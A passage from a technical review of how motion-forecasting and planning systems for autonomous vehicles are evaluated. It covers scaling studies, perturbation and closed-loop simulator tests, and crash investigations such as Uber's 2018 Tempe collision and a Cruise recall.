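The best evidence that these errors will keep falling comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks similar to MotionLM, with 0.9 million to 118 million adjustable parameters. Their data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles driven by Waymo's human safety drivers, more than 300 times as many hours as the two public collections combined. Each training example supplied 5 seconds of history, and the network had to predict the next 11 seconds of motion for eight road users jointly.

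They found that the loss depends on the amount of computation used in training, $C$, roughly as

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty,$$

where $b$ is negative. Every tenfold increase in computation therefore shrinks the part of the loss above $L_\infty$ by the same proportion. If $b$ were −0.1, for example, each tenfold increase would remove about 21% of it. To make the best use of ten times the computation, developers should make the network about four times larger and train it on nearly three times as many examples. The best network for a given budget is about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same budget, which helps because it has to run quickly in a car.

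The loss fell steadily for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists as computation increased more than a hundredfold. The distance errors also fell, for the closest of 12 candidate paths and for the probability-weighted average of all 12. Networks trained only on other road users' tracks learned to predict the Waymo car's motion too, and ten miles of data on other road users improved prediction as much as two or three miles of the car's own driving.

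Baniodeh and colleagues then briefly retrained the networks to drive a car along a set route in a simulator. Ten times a second, the software sampled 128 possible paths and followed one that was close to the others and made good progress. Some of the surrounding cars replayed a log, and others used policies trained by imitation. A 30-second run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much more or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as computation increased, along a similar curve. Open-loop scores and driving therefore improved together when only the scale changed. Earlier studies had often found that better open-loop scores did not lead to better driving, but they compared networks of different designs.

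This is a strong result, but it does not show how much collisions fell, because the failure count also includes runs that only differed from the human's. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a law for distance errors or driving failures. They are also unsure what $L_\infty$ represents. It might be the unpredictability of people, which no forecaster could overcome, but they suspect that limited data, overlapping training examples and the basic set of inputs contribute most. If missing inputs are the cause, as with the unseen slowing in the side-road example, more recordings of the same kind would not lower $L_\infty$.

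### Rare cases in a falling average

An average error can fall while the errors in rare cases get worse. Suppose the final error is 1.20 m in ordinary scenes and 20 m in one dangerous scene in a thousand. The average is 1.22 m. If the ordinary error falls by 5% and the error in the dangerous scene doubles to 40 m, the average still falls to 1.18 m.

*Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested HPTR, a forecaster from 2023, on Argoverse 2. The closest of HPTR's six candidate forecasts had a final error of 1.71 m over all scenes but 20.19 m for left U-turns, which did not occur in its training data. In every one of these U-turns, all six candidates missed by more than 2 m. The paper's version of HPTR, which uses the edges of the road to limit where a forecast can go, reduced the error to 3.84 m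 but still missed by more than 2 m every time.

Waymo's far larger collection surely contains many U-turns. But a log of 5.6 million miles (about 9 million km) would still have a 41% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 10 million km. At the ordinary US crash rate, it would contain about ten crashes. Choosing recordings of rare situations can help more than adding miles. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a study by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that found significant gains from increasing the share of rare scenarios in the training data.

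### Removing irrelevant road users

A forecaster can also get the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by following the positions of parked cars instead of the map. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues looked for this in *Causal Agents* (2022). They had five people watch each scene in Waymo's validation recordings and mark every road user that influenced the driver of the recording car. They counted a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13% of road users in a scene were relevant. They then deleted all the others and had the forecasters predict the recording car's path again. The driver would presumably have driven the same way without the deleted road users, so the forecasts should not have changed.

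Removing irrelevant road users from the scenes hardly changed the average forecasting error. For the forecaster MultiPath++, the error of the closest of six predicted paths rose from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. The average rose so little because the error fell in 43% of scenes, offsetting most of the increase elsewhere. Ignoring direction, the error changed by an average of 0.141 m per scene, or 37.5% of the original average error. Across six versions of three well-known forecasters, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%. The error changed by less than 0.1 m in most scenes, but by more than a metre in some and by up to 8 m in a few. In one scene, the car turned right, but the forecaster no longer included that turn in its predictions after the irrelevant road users were removed.

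Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, a 2023 critique of the test, points out that people judged road users one at a time, while the test removes them in groups.

A related problem is that labellers were told to mark only the car directly in front as relevant in a queue of five cars. Deleting the rest of the queue removes a real sign that the car in front will have to brake. Deleting so many road users also leaves some scenes unnaturally empty. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change fell to 0.051 m, compared with 0.145 m for deleting the relevant ones.

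More training data made the same network more accurate and less sensitive to the deletions. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training also reduced this sensitivity, cutting one network's average change from 0.226 m to 0.183 m.

Newer systems still show some of this dependence. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) looks for road users that influence a planned path from outside the corridor the vehicle could drive through. It found such influence in an end-to-end planner on the nuScenes recordings, but removing it barely changed the planned path. The usual distance score therefore did not reveal the problem, which probably mattered little in those scenes. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) examines several current forecasters using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a forecast among the surrounding road users. It also tests a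 remedy that limits how much information the network can take from those road users.

The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes another remedy. During training, developers run the forecaster a second time with the road user's own track replaced by a dummy, then subtract this second forecast, which can come only from the surroundings, from the original.

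### Changing the shape of the road

When researchers alter other road users, it can be hard to say whether a changed forecast is wrong. *Stay on Track* (2023) gives the example of a car that swerves within its lane, for which it may be reasonable to forecast a move into the opposite lane. A forecast that a car will leave the road at a bend and enter a field is easier to judge.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, used this idea on the first Argoverse collection, which gives two seconds of history and asks for three seconds of future. They left the road behind each car unchanged and added a bend, a double bend or a series of ripples ahead. A search then looked for the shape that sent as much of the forecast as possible off the road. To keep the scenes drivable, the software slowed the car to at most

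$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g R},$$

where $R$ is the radius of the tightest bend, $g$ is gravity and $\mu=0.7$ is the friction between tyres and road. For a radius of 30 m, that is about 32 mph.

Abouelazm and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on 100 Argoverse 2 scenes, with 18 strengths of each kind of alteration. The table gives the share of scenes in which at least one point of the forecast was off the road.

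| Study | Forecaster | Original road | Altered road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahari and colleagues | LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| | WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| | DATF | 2% | 82% |
| | Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | HPTR | 1.5% | 66% |
| | HPTR limited by road edges | 0.2% | 1% |

The rule-based lane follower shows that a car could have stayed on the altered roads. The learned forecasters had the same map, but they could apparently predict well on the original roads without using it properly.

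The search chose the worst road shape for each scene, so the 66% does not estimate how often forecasts would fail on real roads. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) instead averaged over different kinds and degrees of alteration. Wayformer's off-road score on Argoverse 2 still rose about sixfold when the roads were altered, from 0.68 to 4.16. Training with a penalty for leaving the road reduced the score on altered roads to 1.69. These repeat tests used forecasters designed in 2022 and 2023, so they do not establish how the most accurate forecasters of 2026 would do.

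Building road limits into a forecaster prevents off-road forecasts much more effectively than extra training. Bahari and colleagues retrained LaneGCN on altered roads and reduced the share of off-road scenes by only about 30%, while *Stay on Track* reports a reduction of over 90% from forcing forecasts to follow the lanes. Road limits reduced HPTR's ordinary accuracy only slightly, with the final error of the closest of six forecasts rising from 1.71 m to 1.82 m. But Abouelazm and colleagues' limits also enforce the legal direction of travel, so a forecaster that uses them cannot predict that a driver will come the wrong way down a street. It also depends on the map being correct.

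### New places

Benchmarks usually test a forecaster in the cities where its training data came from. Bahari and colleagues searched 80,000 map sections from New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for real counterparts to their artificial roads. They found similar roads, and LaneGCN's forecasts left the road there too, including on South Street in New York. This shows that the failures can occur on real streets, but the researchers had looked for difficult ones, and the traffic in these examples was not recorded on those streets.

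*Beyond Patterns* (2025) tests transfer more directly by training a forecaster in some regions and scoring it in others. It also replaces 20% or 40% of the frames in the test recordings with zeros, and reports that its forecaster remains accurate. Accuracy with missing frames does not imply accuracy in a new city, though, because a forecaster might fill a gap in a track well and still misjudge how readily drivers there give way.

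### Probabilities of unlikely paths

The benchmarks partly and indirectly measure the quality of forecast probabilities. Argoverse 2's brier-minFDE adds $(1-p)^2$ to the final error, where $p$ is the probability given to the closest candidate path. This penalty averages 0.64 for SHARP and 0.70 for Vivekanandan and colleagues' forecaster. A forecaster that gave each of its six paths the same probability would have a penalty of 0.69. The older MTR++ has a lower penalty, 0.51, although its paths are less accurate than SHARP's.

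High penalties show that some very accurate forecasters provide little information about which of their candidates will turn out closest. Their probabilities may still be right, because six candidates that are slight variations on driving straight ahead may be about equally likely.

Developers may also adjust probabilities to suit a benchmark. On Waymo's recordings, Vivekanandan and colleagues applied "temperature scaling" with a value of 0.5. In its usual form, this squares each probability, then rescales the results to add up to one. A forecast with a 95% chance that a car stays put and a 5% chance that it pulls out would become 99.7% and 0.3%. The vehicle in the earlier example, which should brake if the chance of the car pulling out exceeds 1%, would no longer brake. The adjustment may do no harm in a benchmark, but developers would need evidence that the new probabilities matched what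 drivers do before using them in a planner.

A direct test of calibration would collect all the scenes in which the forecaster gave a dangerous path a probability of about 1%, then count how often that path occurred. If the forecaster is accurate, it should occur in about ten of 1,000 such scenes, and 30 would be a clear sign that the forecaster underestimates the danger. Testing forecasts of rarer dangers would require far more scenes, and the public collections would not give a fair count because they over-represent unusual driving.

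The stress tests above do not fill this gap. Bahari and colleagues scored only one path from each forecaster. Roelofs and colleagues used the error of the closest of six predicted paths and a measure of how much the paths overlapped, which by design did not include their probabilities. The scaling study comes closer, since its training loss rewards accurate probabilities, but common situations dominate that loss.

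### One future, and no reactions

Each recording shows only one of the ways a scene could have unfolded, so these tests can check predicted probabilities only across many similar scenes. This works well for common manoeuvres, but there may be no similar scenes to compare for unusual ones.

Altered recordings offer more variety, but they don't show what would really have happened in the altered scene. Roelofs and colleagues deleted road users and relied on people's judgement that the driver would have done the same without them. Bahari and colleagues bent the road and the recorded tracks together. They could check whether a forecast stayed on the road, but not whether a real driver would have slowed down earlier.

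Recorded road users cannot react to the vehicle under test, so an open-loop test cannot score a forecast of how a driver would have responded to a merge that nobody attempted in the recording.

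## Tests of driving decisions in simulated traffic

In a closed-loop test, a simulated vehicle can attempt a merge that nobody attempted in the recording, and its actions affect what happens next. *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that introduced the nuPlan simulator, uses overtaking to explain why this matters. Whether a driver should continue or drop back depends on how other road users respond from moment to moment, and a fixed recording cannot show those responses. But the test results also depend on how the simulator controls the other road users.

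### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

In replayed traffic, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the vehicle does. Their behaviour is real, but it fits only the path the human driver took. If the vehicle moves in front of a car that had no reason to brake in the recording, that car drives into it. Replay can test whether a policy stays on the road and keeps clear of people who ignore it, but it cannot test how the policy negotiates with other road users.

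Rule-based traffic reacts. In nuPlan's version, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old for following the car in front:

$$\text{acceleration}=A\,\big[1-(v/u)^{k}-(h/g)^{2}\big].$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $u$ its target speed, $g$ the gap in front and $h$ the gap it should keep. Developers choose the acceleration limit $A$ and the exponent $k$. With $A=1$ m/s² and $k=4$, a car at half its target speed and with a gap of $2h$ accelerates at about 0.7 m/s². If another vehicle merges in front and cuts the gap to $h/2$, the car brakes at about 3 m/s². Because the simulated car always gives way, a test can show whether a merge works when other drivers cooperate, but not how often they would refuse to let the vehicle in.

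In learned traffic, a network trained on driving logs controls the other cars, or copies of the policy under test do. These simulated drivers can hesitate or refuse to give way if they have learned to. In principle, a test can then measure how well a vehicle negotiates, provided the network has learned how people respond.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe nuPlan's replayed traffic as excessively aggressive and its rule-based traffic as unrealistically passive. They had the simulated vehicle follow the human driver's recorded path in both kinds of traffic, and it scored 94 out of 100 in replayed traffic but 80 in rule-based traffic. The difference came from the other cars, which in the rule-based test no longer moved as they had around the human driver.

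### Accurate forecasts and good driving

Dauner and colleagues also compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same planners. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's proposed path matches the human driver's over 8 seconds. The closed-loop scores cover collisions, progress, comfort and keeping to the road in 15-second tests.

| Planner | Open-loop | Replayed traffic | Rule-based traffic |
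|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned, ignores other road users) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The planner with the best open-loop score received only the route and the vehicle's own movement as input. It matched human paths well because people mostly follow the lane, but in closed-loop tests its small errors compounded and it sometimes left the road. Another planner, PDM-Closed, assumes that all other road users will keep a constant speed and direction. It generates 15 candidate paths, simulates each one and follows the best.

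PDM-Closed has some advantages in this test. Its method of scoring candidate paths closely resembles nuPlan's own, and it uses the same driver model, IDM, as the rule-based traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later nuPlan paper, warns that sharing a model with the traffic may favour a planner. However, PDM-Closed did equally well in replayed traffic, where the other cars do not use IDM.

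Scoring forecasts of other road users on recordings can also be misleading. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues connected eight forecasters to each of two planners in the SUMMIT simulator and rated the driving by safety, speed and smoothness. A forecaster's average error on recordings from the simulator did not reliably predict how well the vehicle drove with it. The error measured during the drives predicted this much better, because each forecaster changed how the vehicle behaved and therefore how other road users reacted. The researchers estimated that this effect explained 77% of the mismatch for one planner and 70% for the other.

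The time needed to compute a forecast also affected driving performance. When the more sophisticated planner had to work in real time, it did best with the simplest forecasts. Assuming constant velocity took a millisecond and gave a driving score of 0.753, while LaneGCN, a neural network, took 24 milliseconds and gave 0.637. When the researchers slowed the simulation thirtyfold, the scores were closer, at 0.761 and 0.742 respectively. These comparisons involve only eight forecasters. The researchers measured safety by the time spent within a metre of another road user, because this planner rarely caused a collision.

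A more direct way to test whether better forecasts help is to give planners perfect ones. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) did this in nuPlan by calculating how the rule-based cars would respond to each plan. They compared the results with those from the planners' own learned forecasts and from no forecasts. The tests used ordinary scenes from a standard set of 1,118 and 80 unusual scenes, including jaywalkers, badly parked vehicles and lane changes in dense traffic.

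| Planner | Ordinary: own forecasts | Ordinary: perfect | Ordinary: none | Unusual: own forecasts | Unusual: perfect | Unusual: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| DIPP | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

Perfect forecasts brought no clear gain in ordinary scenes and lowered the planners' scores in unusual ones. This may be partly because the planners had learned to work with their own imperfect forecasts. However, DTPP collided significantly less often in the unusual scenes when it had perfect forecasts, a safety benefit that is not visible in the total scores.

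Removing the forecasts hurt every planner, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced all future positions with zeros, an input that no planner would normally receive. This cut PDM-Closed's score in rule-based traffic from 92 to 40. When Dauner and colleagues removed forecasting from the same planner, its score fell only to 86.

A better set of paths to choose from helped most in unusual scenes. PDM-Closed considers only paths along its current lane. Adding paths into neighbouring lanes, for a total of 60 candidates, raised the score from 42 to 64, whereas 60 candidates in the current lane scored only 43. A planner that never considers changing lanes cannot use a forecast that another driver would make room. These results therefore do not show that forecasts matter little in real traffic. People are also much harder to predict than simulated cars that follow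 a formula.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Newer open-loop tests are designed to score safety rather than resemblance to a human driver. NAVSIM checks a planner's intended path for the next 4 seconds against replayed traffic. A collision that is the vehicle's fault, or a departure from the drivable area, can reduce the score for the scene to zero. Otherwise the score depends on progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, in which other road users react to the vehicle. It has 220 short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

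Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results from both tests. They found eight systems with a full set of scores, including these five:

| System | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes completed without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
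| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |

The two rankings of the eight systems were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). Distance from the human's path was a much poorer guide to the driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two in a separate set of seven systems, but the correlation calculated from the figures in the paper is −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from chance. Baniodeh and colleagues found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together, but they compared larger and smaller versions of one design.

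NAVSIM is therefore useful for choosing which systems to test further, though its collision component correlated only weakly with the driving score, at 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that component, so it hardly distinguished between them. The measure of progress correlated more strongly, at 0.83. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came only fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that is doubtful because the Bench2Drive scores they used come from a version of the test that reports slow driving separately.

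The driving score itself is an imperfect measure of safety. For $n$ routes, it is

$$DS=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}RC_i\prod_j p_j^{(i)},$$

where $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ completed and each infraction multiplies the result by a penalty $p_j$. Hitting a vehicle multiplies it by 0.6 and hitting a pedestrian by 0.5. A system that completes a route but hits a pedestrian on the way scores 50, the same as one that drives half the route without a mistake and then gets stuck. The share of routes without an infraction is easier to interpret. Even SparseDriveV2, the best of the eight by driving score, failed to finish or committed an infraction on 30% of routes. The routes are deliberately difficult, so this is not an estimate of its failure rate on ordinary roads.

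### Changing a policy's internal forecasts

A closed-loop score shows whether a policy avoided a collision, but not whether it anticipated one. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the internal workings of three networks. Two were driving policies, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning in self-play. The third was SMART, the forecaster that INTERACT uses, which also learns by imitation.

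The researchers divided the area around the vehicle into 64 squares, each 12.5 m wide. They trained a "linear probe", a simple classifier that uses a network's internal numbers, to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. A second probe predicted the vehicle's own future position, which they used as a measure of its plan. To check that the networks contributed to these predictions, they also trained probes on the raw input.

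Probes on the internal numbers generally did better than probes on the raw input. But for the imitation policy, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, stayed below 10% for other vehicles, while it exceeded 50% for the vehicle's own position. The policy evidently represented its own plan much more clearly than the movements of other vehicles, at least in a form that a simple probe could read.

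The researchers then changed the internal forecasts. Let $g_o$ be the numbers that represent another vehicle $o$ in an early part of the network, and $w_l^s$ the direction that the probe associates with square $l$ at future time $s$. They replaced $g_o$ with

$$g'_o=g_o+\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}w_l^s,$$

where $S$ is the set of future times and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This makes the network represent the other vehicle as heading for square $l$. The rest of the network then ran as usual, and the second probe showed whether the plan had changed.

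In some scenes, the researchers moved the forecast for another vehicle so that it conflicted with the plan, to see whether the plan would adapt. In others, they corrected a wrong forecast. The table gives the number of cases in which the plan changed as it should have.

| Change to the internal forecast | Imitation policy | Self-play policy | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict introduced | 28 of 43 | 32 of 53 | 33 of 51 |
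| Error corrected | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Total | 36 of 59 | 37 of 58 | 40 of 64 |

The three networks responded to a changed forecast in 61% to 64% of cases. This is better evidence that forecasts influence plans than a correlation would be, because the researchers left the rest of the scene alone. Responses also depended on what the plan needed to do. The imitation policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where that was appropriate, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where speeding up was appropriate.

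The researchers read the new plans from a probe and did not have the vehicle follow them, so the experiment does not show how many collisions the changes would have prevented or caused. The probe used squares 12.5 m wide, so it could also miss a small but useful adjustment. The paper shows a few examples in which a randomly chosen forecast left the plan unchanged or made it worse, but it does not report how often random changes had an effect.

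In some scenes, the plan stayed close to the path the human took even though the forecasts for other vehicles were wrong. Jeon and colleagues conclude that good planning does not always require precise forecasts. On a straight road, for example, a vehicle can hold its lane correctly while misjudging a car two lanes away. A good driving score is therefore weak evidence of good forecasting. If a vehicle can drive well with wrong forecasts in most test scenes, its score is a poor guide to how it would drive in scenes where a wrong forecast would cause a crash.

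Before collisions, the imitation policy seems to have registered the other vehicle too late. The researchers compared the probe's readings before a collision with its average readings over whole drives. The signal for nearby vehicles became clearly stronger only in the last second. A car at 40 mph needs about 3.5 seconds to stop, so braking with a second's warning would have little chance of preventing the crash. The self-play policy showed a similar pattern, based on far fewer collisions. However, the sample included only drives that ended in a collision, so it would miss any drives in which the policies noticed a danger earlier and avoided it.

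Both policies also left the road more often when Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles from the simulation, although this should have made driving easier. Nearly all the training scenes had contained other vehicles, and the policies apparently came to depend on them, perhaps as a clue to where the road went. The effect was smaller in policies trained on more data.

### Imitation and self-play compared

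In the same study, Jeon and colleagues tested both driving policies in one simulator, on scenes not used to train either one, so their training methods can be compared. The self-play policy trained on the recorded scenes without copying the human drivers' actions. The table shows the results after training on 10,000 scenes, averaged over three training runs.

| Result | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
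| Reached the destination | 61.5% | 98.9% |
| Left the road | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| Collided with a vehicle | 7.3% | 2.3% |

The imitation policy still did worse than the self-play policy when it was trained on more recordings. With 80,000 scenes, it reached its destination in 58.7% of cases and had a collision rate of 7.3%. In self-play, a policy is trained on the results of its own mistakes, which may explain much of the difference. But self-play also rewards a policy for reaching its destination, so comparing how often the policies arrive favours self-play.

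Jeon and colleagues suggest that self-play may have made the simulated drivers more predictable to one another, because even the probe trained on raw input did better with self-play traffic than with the imitation policy's data. A low collision rate among such drivers does not imply a low rate among human drivers. The test also left out every scene with traffic lights or an overpass, because the simulator could not handle them.

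Distelzweig and colleagues compared learned planners with hand-written rules by having each generate 15 candidate paths and choosing among them in the same way. In ordinary scenes, the best planner trained purely by imitation, DiffusionPlanner, scored 91.1, close to the rules' 92.3. In unusual scenes, it scored 25.8, while the rules scored 41.9. Imitation had apparently taught it to handle common situations but not rare ones.

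### Traffic around an emergency vehicle

Drivers pull over, stop at green lights or squeeze into another lane to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the vehicle itself may cross a red light. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates seven such situations by linking CARLA to SUMO, a simulator of whole traffic networks. In two, traffic clears a path for the emergency vehicle. In four, the emergency vehicle crosses a junction against a red light or stop sign, and in the last it uses the shoulder to turn right.

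In an open-loop test, the researchers recorded one episode of each simulated traffic situation and ran seven learned forecasters on the recordings without retraining them. The best forecaster had an average error of 1.88 m over 5 seconds. Assuming that every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction gave a lower error of 1.44 m.

| Situation | Constant velocity | Best learned forecaster overall |
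|---|---|---|
| Vehicles merge out of the emergency vehicle's lane | 1.17 m | 1.43 m |
| Emergency vehicle crosses a red light, with crossing traffic | 0.68 m | 1.64 m |
| Emergency vehicle crosses at a stop sign, with crossing traffic | 2.86 m | 2.50 m |
| Average of all seven situations | 1.44 m | 1.88 m |

Crossing traffic at a stop sign was the hardest case for most forecasters, probably because the other drivers had to respond to the emergency vehicle while negotiating with each other. It was also one of the few cases in which a learned forecaster did better than one that assumed constant velocity.

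These results suggest distribution shift, but they do not show that sirens caused it. The forecasters were trained on data from other cities and sensors, or from motorway traffic. In the four junction situations, the siren was off and the other drivers followed ordinary rules. Simulated cars may also move more steadily than real ones, which would favour the constant-velocity assumption. The 7,062 scored samples overlap and come from only seven episodes, so a single odd movement can affect a result considerably.

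Zhu and colleagues also asked five models that process images and text to classify 105 videos as normal, near-miss or collision. The most accurate model was right 70% of the time, but its detailed scores imply that it called every video normal and so missed all the dangerous ones.

### Whether simulated drivers behave like real ones

The main objection to tests in learned traffic is that the simulated drivers may reproduce the vehicle's prediction errors. In the side-road example, a forecaster that had no data on the other car's slight slowing learned that 91% of drivers yield, when the true figure was 64%. If a network that drives the simulated cars were trained on the same logs, with the same information missing, those cars would also yield 91% of the time. In 1,000 simulated attempts, about 90 drivers would fail to yield, compared with 360 on the road. The closed-loop test would therefore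 seem to confirm the forecast, and running it a million times would not correct the error.

Rule-based traffic does not inherit this error, so it is a useful second check, but it is unrealistic in other ways. In nuPlan, its drivers keep strictly to the middle of the lane. Pedestrians do not react, even in the reactive version, because the simulator replays their recorded movements.

Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition, measures how closely learned traffic resembles recorded traffic. Its realism score combines how vehicles move, how they interact and how well they keep to the road. Jeon and colleagues' imitation policy scored nearly 0.7, which they describe as close to the competition's 2023 results, but it had a collision rate of about 7% in 9-second scenes. A 9-second drive at 30 mph covers 0.075 miles, so this rate would mean roughly one collision per mile. US drivers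 crash about once every 535,000 miles. The simulator also counts contacts too slight for anyone to report, but these can hardly explain such a large difference. A policy can score well despite a very unrealistic crash rate because crashes make up only a small part of the score.

The most useful check would be to run the same software in simulation and on the road and compare the results, but none of the studies in this section did so. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that road tests would be the best way to measure how forecasts affect driving, and say they used a simulator because of the cost. The nearest thing to such a comparison is Wayve's claim, mentioned earlier, that tests in GAIA-3 closely matched real driving.

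## Crash investigations and recalls that involved a wrong forecast

Crashes on public roads involve real drivers and pedestrians, so their causes do not depend on how well a simulator imitates people. In the United States, two federal agencies gather evidence about these crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must send it a "Part 573" report describing the defect and the remedy.

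A robotaxi recall usually means a software update. The company owns the whole fleet, and in the first four recalls described below, it had updated every vehicle before it filed the recall report. The company also writes that report, so its account of what went wrong may favour its own software. The NTSB's investigation of a fatal crash in 2018 is more independent and much more detailed.

### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe

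On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The SUV was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the system's recordings.

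Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its track history and a typical goal for its class. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, and the software assumed that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier track.

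| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
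| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors kept detecting the woman, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. When the classification briefly stayed the same, the software assigned her a goal suited to a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel parallel to the SUV.

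At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling at 44.8 mph, about 74 m from the point of impact. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the SUV could have stopped in about 42 m. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 22 m away. Even if it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the SUV would have needed about 27 m to stop.

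The software then suppressed emergency braking for another second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

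The wrong forecast was only one of the causes. The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

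Engineers appear to have written the rule that discarded the track, rather than a network learning it from logs. The problem it caused is still relevant to learned forecasters because they also depend on the track they receive. As described earlier, forecasters made larger errors when tested on shortened histories.

### Cruise's left turn

On 3 June 2022 a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, began a left turn at traffic lights without a green arrow. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph, above the 25 mph limit, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right into the road the Cruise car was entering. A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The oncoming car went straight on instead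 and hit the right rear of the Cruise car, which had stopped in the junction.

The car's lane made a right turn seem likely, but its speed was evidence against one, because the driver would have had to slow by half before turning. With the friction value used earlier, 0.7, a car can take a turn with a radius of 10 m at no more than about 19 mph. If the forecaster had given both paths a substantial probability, the planner might have looked for a position that was safe in either case, though there may not have been one.

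Cruise defended the decision, saying that the software had to choose between two risks and picked the one with the least potential for a serious collision. It also cited the police report, which placed most of the fault on the other driver. NHTSA described the defect less favourably, writing that the software might "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" or react too little when a road user suddenly changed path (quoted in Claims Journal's *GM’s Cruise Recalls 80 Self-Driving Cars Due to Risk of Crash*, 2022). Cruise says in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a longer version of the filing, that it filed at NHTSA's suggestion.

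Cruise at first stopped its cars from making such turns and reduced the area where they drove. On 6 July it released new software with better prediction and concluded that this version would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. The recall covered 80 vehicles.

### Cruise and the articulated bus

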